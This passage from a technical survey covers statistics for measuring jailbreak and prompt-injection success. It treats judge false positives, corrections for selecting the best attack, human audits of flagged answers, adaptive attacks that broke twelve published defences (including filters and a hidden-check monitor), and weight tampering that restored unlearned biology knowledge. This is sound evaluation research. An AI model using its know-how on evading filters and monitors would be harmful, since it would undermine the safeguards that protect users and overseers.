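| Zoom correction | 15.4% to 39.6% | No guarantee for a particular winner |
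| Conditional | 0% to 34.6% | Very wide when rivals are close |
| Hybrid | 12.9% to 34.8% | No guarantee for a particular winner |

The conditional and hybrid methods also work with correlated errors if the evaluator knows the correlations. When the attacks are tested on the same list of behaviours, the evaluator can estimate the correlations from the results for each behaviour, but only roughly if the list has 100 behaviours.

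A paper from 2026 shortens the conditional intervals by making the choice itself slightly random. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick candidate $j$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{T_j}{\tau s}\right),$$

where $T_j$ is the candidate's score, $s$ is the spread of all the scores and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. A higher score still makes a candidate more likely to be chosen. With typical scores from the 20 equal attacks and the paper's standard amount of randomness, the top scorer would be the choice about 69% of the time and the runner-up about 16%.

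The analyst knows these probabilities exactly, so the correction can use them instead of the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. A narrow win then no longer implies that the winner might have had a huge error. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the usual conditional intervals were 70% longer than the new ones when the candidates were close and 18.5% longer when they were well separated. The new intervals were also at most as long as those from the zoom correction, which failed to reach the promised coverage for a particular winner.

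The method requires the evaluator to use the random choice, so it cannot correct for a conventional choice made earlier. A developer might reasonably object to deploying the second-safest defence because of a random draw, but the objection is weaker when the evaluator is only choosing which attack to study further.

### Auditing an update to a chosen checkpoint

The bias from choosing a checkpoint can be useful when a developer tests the next update. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer who picks the best of several checkpoints on one set of test items, trains an update of it, and asks whether the update is better. The chosen checkpoint's score on the old items is inflated, which makes the update look worse by comparison. Reusing those items, instead of following the usual advice to compare the two on fresh ones, therefore tends to prevent false claims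 of improvement.

Their test counts the items that the update fixed, $b$, and the items that it newly got wrong, $c$. If the update is no better than the checkpoint, each of these changes is at most as likely to be a fix as an error, so the chance of at least $b$ fixes is at most

$$p=2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}.$$

The developer accepts the update if $p$ is at most 0.05. Twelve fixes and four new errors give $p = 0.038$, which is low enough, but eleven and five give 0.105. Chen and Li prove that the error rate stays below 5% for whichever checkpoint won, even if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same items. This holds because every fix requires an item that the old checkpoint got wrong, and such items made that checkpoint less likely to win.

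Reused items also need fewer new evaluations. A fresh item needs two, one for each model, but a reused item needs only one. With 256 old items, 256 new evaluations therefore give 256 comparisons instead of 128. In experiments on word inflection and the classification of customer requests, the method blocked harmful updates, but it did not choose more accurate models overall than a well-calibrated fresh test with the same number of new evaluations.

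For a safety evaluation, an item would be a behaviour and a correct answer would be a successful defence. The proof holds only if the developer fixes the training recipe for the update before seeing the results on the old items, so it does not cover developers who patch the particular jailbreaks that their last evaluation found. The protection also works in only one direction, because a lucky score for the old checkpoint can make an update appear to have reduced safety when it has not.

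### Attacks outside the list

All these methods take the list of candidates as given. The zoom correction can cover the true rate of the strongest attack in a portfolio, but an attack that nobody ran doesn't enter the formula. A corrected interval based on the original tests of PixelDefend, an image defence that later failed against stronger attacks, would still have been far too optimistic.

Correcting for selection usually lowers the reported success rate of the strongest tested attack. If the correction lowers it from 27.5% to 22.6%, the new figure is a better estimate of how often that attack works, but the model is no safer. Adding an untested attack can raise the best attacker's true success rate but cannot lower it.

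## How judging errors accumulate

ASR@N and union coverage count a behaviour as broken after one recorded success, so a single wrong verdict can change the result. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge marks each failed attempt as a success with probability $f$, the false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

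$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

With $f=0.1\%$ and $N=1{,}000$, this is 63%, so a perfectly safe model would get an attack success rate of about 63%.

| False-positive rate per attempt | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

For union coverage, $N$ is the total number of attempts across all strategies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, twenty useless strategies with 50 attempts each would also give 63% coverage.

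To keep false successes below 5% at 1,000 attempts, $f$ must be below about 0.005%. Confirming that with 95% confidence would require the judge to make no errors on about 58,000 failed attempts labelled by people. Validation sets are much smaller. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. The published rates imply that HarmBench's classifier marked 52 of the 326 harmless answers, or 16%, as harmful. Its error rate on plain refusals is probably far lower, but a set of this size is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

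### Errors that repeat and successes that the judge misses

Judging errors on the same behaviour are rarely independent. If $f$ differs between behaviours, the false success rate after $N$ attempts is $\mathbb{E}[1-(1-f)^N]$, which has the same form and limits as ASR@N. For an average $f$ of 0.1%, this rate is therefore at most about 63% after 1,000 attempts. If the judge is always wrong about one behaviour in 1,000 and always right about the rest, the rate stays at 0.1% however many attempts the evaluator makes.

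Errors repeat when a model keeps giving similar harmless answers that the judge misclassifies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of answering safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often labeled harmful.

Judges also miss real successes. Let $r$ be the true-positive rate, the chance that the judge recognises a success. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, each attempt has probability $rp$ of producing a recognised success, so missing half of the successes at random has about the same effect as making half as many attempts. With $p=1\%$, $r=50\%$ and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one recognised success is still 99.3%.

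More attempts don't correct the error if the judge misses the same kind of answer every time. Gao took answers that the judges had correctly marked as harmful and put a refusal sentence in front of the unchanged text. This reversed 39% to 88% of the verdicts by three general-purpose language models (the 88% comes from only 16 answers), but 0.4% of those by HarmBench's classifier. A model that habitually apologises and then complies could look safe to a judge with this weakness after any number of attempts.

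### From the measured rate to the true rate

For one attempt per behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues give the link between the true success rate $\alpha$ and the average measured rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=r\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These rates result if $r$ and $f$ are 90% and 30% on the first model but 76% and 16% on the second.

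A judge's error rate can differ between target models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's answers shifted a judge's error rate by up to 0.24. In programming, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the judge's errors again for each new target model.

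Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{r-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with $r$ and $f$ estimated from human labels and a confidence interval that reflects their uncertainty. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. If $r-f$ is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate.

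To extend the formula to $N$ attempts, note that each attempt on a behaviour produces a flagged answer, genuine or not, with probability $s=f+(r-f)p$. If the judge's errors are independent for a given behaviour,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured ASR@}N]=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\big(1-f-(r-f)p\big)^N\right].$$

Suppose 20% of behaviours break on every attempt, the rest never do, and the judge's false-positive rate per attempt, $f$, is 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts on each behaviour, the measured rate is 71%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true 20% if the evaluator replaces $f$ with 63%, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. But a small error in $f$ changes the estimate greatly. The corrected rate is 2% if the evaluator puts $f$ at 0.12%, and 35% if the evaluator puts it at 0.08%.

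Iyengar derives a related formula for problem-solving, where a user generates many answers and submits one that a checker accepts. For a single problem or behaviour, the chance that a flagged answer exists and that one picked at random is genuine is

$$\frac{rp}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The fraction $rp/s$ is the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are genuine. The table shows a hard behaviour with $p=0.05\%$, $r=90\%$ and $f=0.1\%$.

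| Attempts | Judge flags at least one answer | A randomly picked flagged answer exists and is genuine | At least one real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 24% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 31% | 99% |

After 10,000 attempts, at least one has almost certainly elicited the behaviour, but a flagged answer presented as proof would be a false alarm more than two-thirds of the time.

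### A human audit of flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined how often flagged jailbreaks are genuine. It tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, using five attacks: repeated plain requests, two searches for adversarial suffixes, a search that rewrites its prompts, and Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues' method of randomly altering the text. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers from 0 to 1, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5. They counted an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work.

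By the published counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful. But it also reports that there were fewer answers at each step up the harm scale, which fits the counts.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Many did little better than guessing. For example, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The set contained only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so these figures don't measure the judges' accuracy on all answers. It left out most of the easy refusals, which any judge would probably get right.

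In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by StrongREJECT's precision on that attack's answers.

### When multiplying by precision works

With one attempt per behaviour, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision removes the false successes and leaves $r\alpha$, the rate of successes that the judge recognised. Gao recommends this correction for HarmBench's classifier, whose precision of 0.835 would lower a reported rate by about 16%. The correction doesn't recover successes that the judge missed. People judged 45% of Gao's 596 answers harmful, but one of the language-model judges flagged only 8.4%. That judge's precision was 94%, so the correction would lower its rate to 7.9%, even further below the human figure.

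With many attempts, multiplication can remove too much. Suppose a behaviour has $K$ flagged answers, each genuine with probability $\pi$. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is genuine is $1-(1-\pi)^K$, not $\pi$. When $\pi$ varies between behaviours with an average of $\bar\pi$, and each flagged behaviour has $K$ flagged answers,

$$\bar\pi \;\le\; \text{share of flagged behaviours truly broken} \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar\pi)^K.$$

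With an average precision of 22% and ten flagged answers per behaviour, the share of flagged behaviours with at least one genuine success lies between 22% and 92%. Multiplying the measured rate by the precision gives the lower limit, which is correct only if each behaviour's flagged answers are all genuine or all false. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per behaviour, so it had the most opportunity to collect several flagged answers, and multiplication may have understated its success rate more than those of the other attacks. The audit shows that Best-of-N's measured rate was badly inflated, but not that it was the weakest attack.

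*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) instead applies $1-(1-\pi)^K$ to each behaviour, using one estimate of $\pi$ for all of them. This gives the upper limit if the estimate is right, and the paper acknowledges that precision may differ between behaviours. In one test on a defended model, only 65 answers were flagged, so a person read them all. The success rate was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT and 11.7% according to the human labels.

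Schwinn and colleagues also advise evaluators to collect several flagged answers per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, 13 flagged answers give a 95% chance that at least one is genuine, but only if they are independent, since extra versions of the same false alarm don't help.

The number of flagged answers required must also grow with the number of attempts. If $f$ is 0.1%, requiring three flagged answers instead of one lowers the false success rate at 1,000 attempts from 63% to 8%. At 10,000 attempts, an unbreakable behaviour has ten false alarms on average, and the false success rate under the same rule is 99.7%.

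### Why searching against a judge finds its mistakes

An automated attack often uses a judge's score to decide which prompts to keep, so it keeps prompts that produce harmful answers and prompts whose harmless answers mislead the judge. Suppose a fraction $p$ of answers are harmful, and the judge flags a fraction $r$ of the harmful answers and $f$ of the harmless ones. False successes outnumber real ones when $f(1-p)$ is larger than $rp$. With $r=90\%$ and $f=0.1\%$, the share of flagged answers that are harmful is 99% when $p$ is 10%, 47% when $p$ is 0.1%, and 8% when $p$ is 0.01%. A better defence lowers $p$, so a larger share of the successes are false even if the judge is no worse.

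The first flagged success is also more likely to be false the later it appears, because a long run of failures suggests a low $p$. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on mathematics problems by having experts check answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the answers accepted within two attempts were wrong. The share was 35% for answers that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight.

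Training an attacker on the judge's scores can make judging errors worse by steering the attacker towards answers with a high $f$. *All you need to break LLMs* describes an attack that repeatedly trains a prompt-writing model on the prompts StrongREJECT scored highest. On a model with the Circuit Breaker defence, the trained attacker broke 72% of new behaviours and the untrained version broke 25%, according to StrongREJECT. Under HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in the training, the figures were 60% and 50%, so the lead shrank from 47 points to 10. Part of the change may come from the classifier's false alarms, which could have raised the untrained version's score. On two other defended models, the trained attacker led by at least 20 points under both judges, so it had learned more than how to exploit StrongREJECT's errors.

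### Second judges, panels and human checks

Scoring the final results with a different judge from the one used in the search removes the errors that the two judges don't share. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, used one judge to build its test cases and another to score the final results. People then checked equal numbers of successes and failures from each judge. They agreed with the first judge 94% of the time and with the second 98%, and every disagreement was a false success. Since successes made up half of each sample, this implies that about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were false.

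The second judge should differ from the first in its training method or data. As Chouldechova and colleagues note, Huang and colleagues trained their judge and the scoring model that picked answers for it to judge in the same way on similar data, so the two may well have made the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes also limit panels. If five independent judges each have a false-positive rate of 1%, at least four will wrongly flag the same answer about once in 20 million attempts. But if one harmless answer in 1,000 misleads all five, the panel's rate is at least 0.1%, and the false success rate at 1,000 attempts is back to 63% or more. When the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

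$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 on a text-classification task, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51.

Iyengar shows that, given enough attempts, majority voting lowers precision whenever it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers misled at least six of eight judges. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%. But on a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

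A panel can still help as a second check. The AI4I panel rejected between 6% and 85% of flagged successes, so an evaluator can't safely apply a correction from one attack or model to another.

A stricter threshold has a similarly uneven effect. In *All you need to break LLMs*, Best-of-N broke 55% of behaviours on the Circuit Breaker model when a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 counted as success, but 5% when the threshold was raised to 0.8. A higher threshold removes some real successes along with the false ones.

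Human checks are the most dependable remedy, and they require fairly little reading because one genuine success is enough to count a behaviour as broken. For each flagged behaviour, a person reads flagged answers until they find a genuine success. If 22% of flagged answers are genuine, this takes four or five readings on average for a behaviour that has been broken. The share of behaviours confirmed this way is a lower bound on the share broken, as long as the human labels are right. Missed successes are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of refusals. Reading the unflagged answers with the highest scores is likely to find more of them than reading a random sample.

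### A rising curve without any vulnerability

False positives can also produce a convincing growth curve. Suppose 30% of behaviours break every time, the other 70% never do, and $f$ is 0.01%.

| Attempts | True ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 100% |

An evaluator who saw only the measured rates would conclude that repeated attempts break the model. If $f$ varies between behaviours and is often close to zero, the false successes can follow a power law, as real ones do. If $f$ has a minimum above zero, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially and any true plateau disappears from the data.

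A forecast that fits the measured success rates doesn't rule out judging errors. SABER's forecasts came close to the measured rates under two different judges, which shows that it can predict a judge's verdicts whether or not they are correct. In contrast, Iyengar forecast how often a selected answer would be right, a rate that levels off because the checker selecting the answers makes errors. In a simulation with such a checker, a power law fitted to 32 attempts kept predicting growth and missed the later success rates by 7.6 percentage points on average. A model that included the checker's errors missed by 1.9 points.

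An evaluator can find out which kind of growth a curve shows by having people check flagged successes from different stages of the run. If 90% of behaviours first flagged within 100 attempts have a genuine success, but only 10% of those first flagged after 5,000 do, most of the late rise comes from judging errors. A forecast should then use the confirmed successes, because a curve fitted to the raw verdicts would include false alarms in its predictions for every larger $N$.

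## What a stronger adversary does to the number

Even if an evaluator has corrected for selection and checked every flagged answer by hand, the number covers only the strategies in the portfolio. An attacker can study the defence before choosing a strategy, and the forecasts discussed so far don't account for that choice.

### Why tested strategies set no limit

Let $A(s,D)$ be the true success rate of strategy $s$ against defence $D$. At best, an evaluator knows this rate for every strategy in the portfolio. The evaluator wants to use those rates to derive an upper limit on the success rate of a strategy that nobody has tried.

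Without further assumptions, no formula can convert the portfolio results into a useful upper limit on a stronger adversary's success rate. For any evaluated defence $D$, there could be a second defence, $D'$, that answers every prompt sent during the evaluation exactly as $D$ does but complies with all other requests. Both defences produce the same table of results, so any formula based on the table gives them the same limit. A strategy that uses new prompts succeeds every time against $D'$, so the only limit that is correct for both defences is 100%.

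A developer can build something close to $D'$ by accident. A filter trained on a public list of jailbreaks may learn to recognise those prompts and little else, and will then score well on any test that uses the same list. A secret test set reduces this problem. Maple and colleagues don't disclose which attacks the MLCommons benchmark uses, so developers can't train on them directly.

Forecasting methods get below 100% by assuming that new strategies come from the same pool as the tested ones. Extreme value theory, for example, requires independent draws from one source. An adaptive attacker doesn't draw at random but looks for

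$$s^*(D)=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal S}A(s,D),$$

the most successful strategy against this defence among all those the attacker could use, $\mathcal S$. Suppose that one strategy in 5,000 breaks 90% of behaviours and the rest break 1%. An evaluator who tests 50 random strategies will probably see only the 1% kind, and will correctly forecast about 1% for the next random strategy. An attacker who finds one of the rare strategies will still break 90%.

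### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how large this gap can be. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks. The rest use a separate filter or a check supposedly hidden from the attacker.

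Every attack followed the same cycle of proposing texts, testing them on the defended system and revising the most promising ones. Depending on the defence, the team used gradients, a trained attacker model, an automated search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or human contestants.

For prompt injection, the search used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The baseline was one fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table gives the template's success rate, then the search's. MetaSecAlign is a Llama model trained to resist injections, so even its first row includes one of the 12 defences.

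| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
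| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The template scored 0% in 12 of these 24 combinations, and in those 12 the search scored anywhere from 47% to 89%. A static score of zero gave almost no indication of the adaptive success rate, though it gave some indication of rank. PIGuard and MELON, which scored 0% under the template on both Gemini and MetaSecAlign, were the two hardest defences for the search to break on Gemini, and the hardest and third hardest on MetaSecAlign. On GPT-5 Mini, the template did not distinguish between defences.

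The defences against jailbreaks did no better. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful processing, failed on 100% of HarmBench behaviours against the trained attacker. RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, failed on 98%.

Some of the search's lead over the template may come from extra attempts, since it could make hundreds of queries per scenario. Knowing the defence also helps, and one comparison isolates that effect. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing how it worked, and in 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and its code.

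Human attackers did better still. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with one run of a search that varied greatly between runs. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios, and only the best of them, who succeeded in 75%, beat the search. But the contestants didn't know which defences were in place, and might have done better if they had.

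As in Gray Swan's competition, the share of submissions that succeeded can depend on where people focused their effort. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded against PromptGuard, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

We can also forecast from these results by treating defences, rather than strategies, as the sample. If the 12 were a random sample of published defences and all 12 failed, we could be 95% confident that at least 78% of such defences would fail. The sample was not random, because Nasr and colleagues chose the defences for variety and excluded some designs that their attack could not break. Still, the 12 failures are probably a better guide to how a new filter or protective prompt will perform than its own score on a static test.

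### When an adaptive attack fails

A failed adaptive attack tests only one more strategy. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, reports trying a program that optimises injections against a particular model. The program got no signal about which candidate injections were better, so it could not improve them. The paper does not count these failed runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

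Small changes can make a failed attack succeed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler broke Circuit Breakers with a 100% success rate by making three changes to an attack from the defense's original evaluation. That attack altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it required access to the weights.

A different kind of search can also beat a defence with a smaller budget. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a classifier guarding the open model Vicuna-7B cut the success rate of one search from 74% to 3%. A second search, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, reached 19% with a thirtieth of the budget. An evaluator who had run only the first search would have reported 3%, and a larger budget for that search might not have revealed this weakness.

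The same study found that testing safeguards separately can't replace attacking the whole system, because estimates built from separate tests were lower than the attack success rate against the combined system in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

Some defences offer a better reason for confidence than a low score. In "plan-then-execute" designs, an agent settles its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. That guarantee comes from the system's structure and doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. But these designs suit only a limited range of tasks and can't be used when an agent must choose its next step from what it reads.

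In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence it didn't break was output filtering, in which ordinary code checks each answer before the user receives it. Output filtering leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. That result covers only those attacks, but the design gives another reason for confidence, because a prompt cannot persuade the code to skip its check. An attacker would have to get the secret out in a form that the code doesn't recognise.

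### Why image tests nearly converge

Image classification offers the best case for extrapolating from a portfolio. The standard test limits how far the attacker may change any pixel and gives the attacker full access to the model. The attacker then has to solve a well-defined problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change made to the picture, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to a pixel. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong the classifier $f$ is.

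The usual portfolio for this test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two follow the gradient with automatically chosen step sizes, one searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, and one uses no gradients. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared AutoAttack with a portfolio of 17 attacks on the ten highest-ranked defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The larger portfolio lowered the measured accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.99 percentage points, and by less than 0.2 points for nine of the ten defences.

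Many of the 17 attacks are variants of one gradient method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 17 independent attacks would be. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent check in *Adversarial Frontiers*, using attacks that search for the smallest successful alteration. They chose the best combinations of these attacks on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. Under the per-pixel limit, AutoAttack outperformed the new portfolio by only 0.2 points on average.

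The agreement was weaker when the limit applied to the overall size of the alteration (its Euclidean length). The new portfolio then lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one model. Attacks have therefore come closest to converging under the most heavily studied limit. The ranking of defences also depends on the size of the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted Euclidean length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

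Convergence depends on conditions that language model evaluations mostly lack.

| Condition | Standard image tests | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Pictures within a fixed distance of the original | Almost any text, often over several turns |
| Guidance for the search | A gradient that usually points towards a stronger attack | Separate words, with large and unpredictable effects from small changes |
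| Access | Full | Often only the model's answers |
| Success | The label is wrong | Often a judge's opinion |
| Defences | Mostly training against attacks, which leaves gradients usable | Training, prompts, filters and hidden checks, often combined |

AutoAttack also differs from a list of jailbreak templates because each of its attacks searches for a new alteration for every picture and every defence. The test therefore covers much of what an adversary could choose to do. Searches against language models adapt in the same way, but they have not converged. In the comparison with human contestants, who broke every scenario, a single search left 31% unbroken.

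Even for images, agreement between attacks doesn't prove that a robustness number is accurate. Scionis and colleagues note that they measure robustness relative to their pool of attacks, and that the pool doesn't fairly test defences that hide their gradients, as the rounding step did in Goodfellow's example. If every attack in a pool fails for the same reason, the results will agree but overstate robustness.

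### Testing with more access than the attacker has

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests language models under stronger attacks than they are expected to face in use. It compares attacks through the prompt with tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activity. If tampering always succeeded more often than any prompt could, an evaluator could use its success rate as a cautious estimate for prompts that nobody has tried.

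The main experiment tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks could restore. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and of the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would give about 25%.

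| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) was especially effective. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. In a smaller jailbreaking experiment, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on eight of nine models, all but the one trained to comply with everything.

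Fine-tuning gave high estimates, but other kinds of tampering were better at predicting which models were weak. Changes to internal activity, removal of unimportant weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. When results from four attacks were used as predictors, the correlation with the worst prompt attack rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering.

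The correlations were weaker for the Institute's attack. Success on one set of biology questions poorly predicted results on the Institute's own biology test. The jailbreaking experiment used nine models, too few to establish a correlation with single-turn prompt attacks. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack, but generally did not exceed it. All the models also came from the same Llama model, and most of the 65 were successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

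Nor does logic guarantee that tampering gives an upper limit. Let $v_{\text{prompt}}$ and $v_{\text{tamper}}$ be the success rates of the best possible attackers with each kind of access, and let $u_{\text{tamper}}$ be the true success rate of the tampering attacks that the evaluator ran. Someone with the weights can also send prompts, so

$$v_{\text{prompt}}\le v_{\text{tamper}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{\text{tamper}}\le v_{\text{tamper}}.$$

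Neither inequality determines whether $u_{\text{tamper}}$ is above or below $v_{\text{prompt}}$. The 64 of 65 pattern is empirical, and a better prompt attack could change it.

The estimate may also be too pessimistic to be useful. For Representation Rerouting, tampering restored accuracy to 66%, but the best prompt attack reached only 28%. A developer can't tell how much of that gap undiscovered prompts could close. Fine-tuning the model also doesn't test external filters, which may stop a prompt even if the model would answer it. For a model with public weights, however, tampering is a realistic threat, and 66% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

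### Attackers with limited skill, time and access

One could object that *The Attacker Moves Second* uses stronger attacks than most real attackers could manage. Most have little skill, time or access, and many copy a published jailbreak. A portfolio matched to these people could predict how often they will succeed, even if it puts no upper limit on an expert's success rate.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They also gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which an outside attacker often wouldn't see.

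Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search against a live target from their leaderboard because of the extra cost, and they appropriately describe the resulting standard as a minimal level of resilience against static attacks. They add that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Their finding of no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of how those models would fare against attackers who search.

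How useful a matched portfolio is depends on the mixture of attackers. If a fraction $w$ of them adapt, the overall success rate is

$$(1-w)\,U_{\text{static}}+w\,U_{\text{adaptive}}.$$

Attacks on Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign succeed 1% of the time for non-adaptive attackers and 99% of the time for adaptive ones. If one attacker in a hundred is adaptive, the overall success rate is about 2%, and adaptive attackers account for half of the successes. A developer might reasonably accept 2% for something like fraud, where harm grows with the number of successes, but the overall rate is a poor measure of safety if a single success could be catastrophic. The rate can also rise quickly, because unskilled attackers can copy a working method once a skilled attacker publishes it.

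The search also needed few queries on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it broke half of the scenarios within 13. PIGuard slowed it considerably. The search eventually broke 71% of scenarios, but only about 36% within the first 46 queries. This delay could matter a great deal if the operator bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, but it matters much less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system.

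Attackers' skill also changes as the models that help them improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were open models without their safety training, and each used methods that imitate human persuasion and rewriting. For each target, the results roughly followed

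$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=a+b\,\delta,$$

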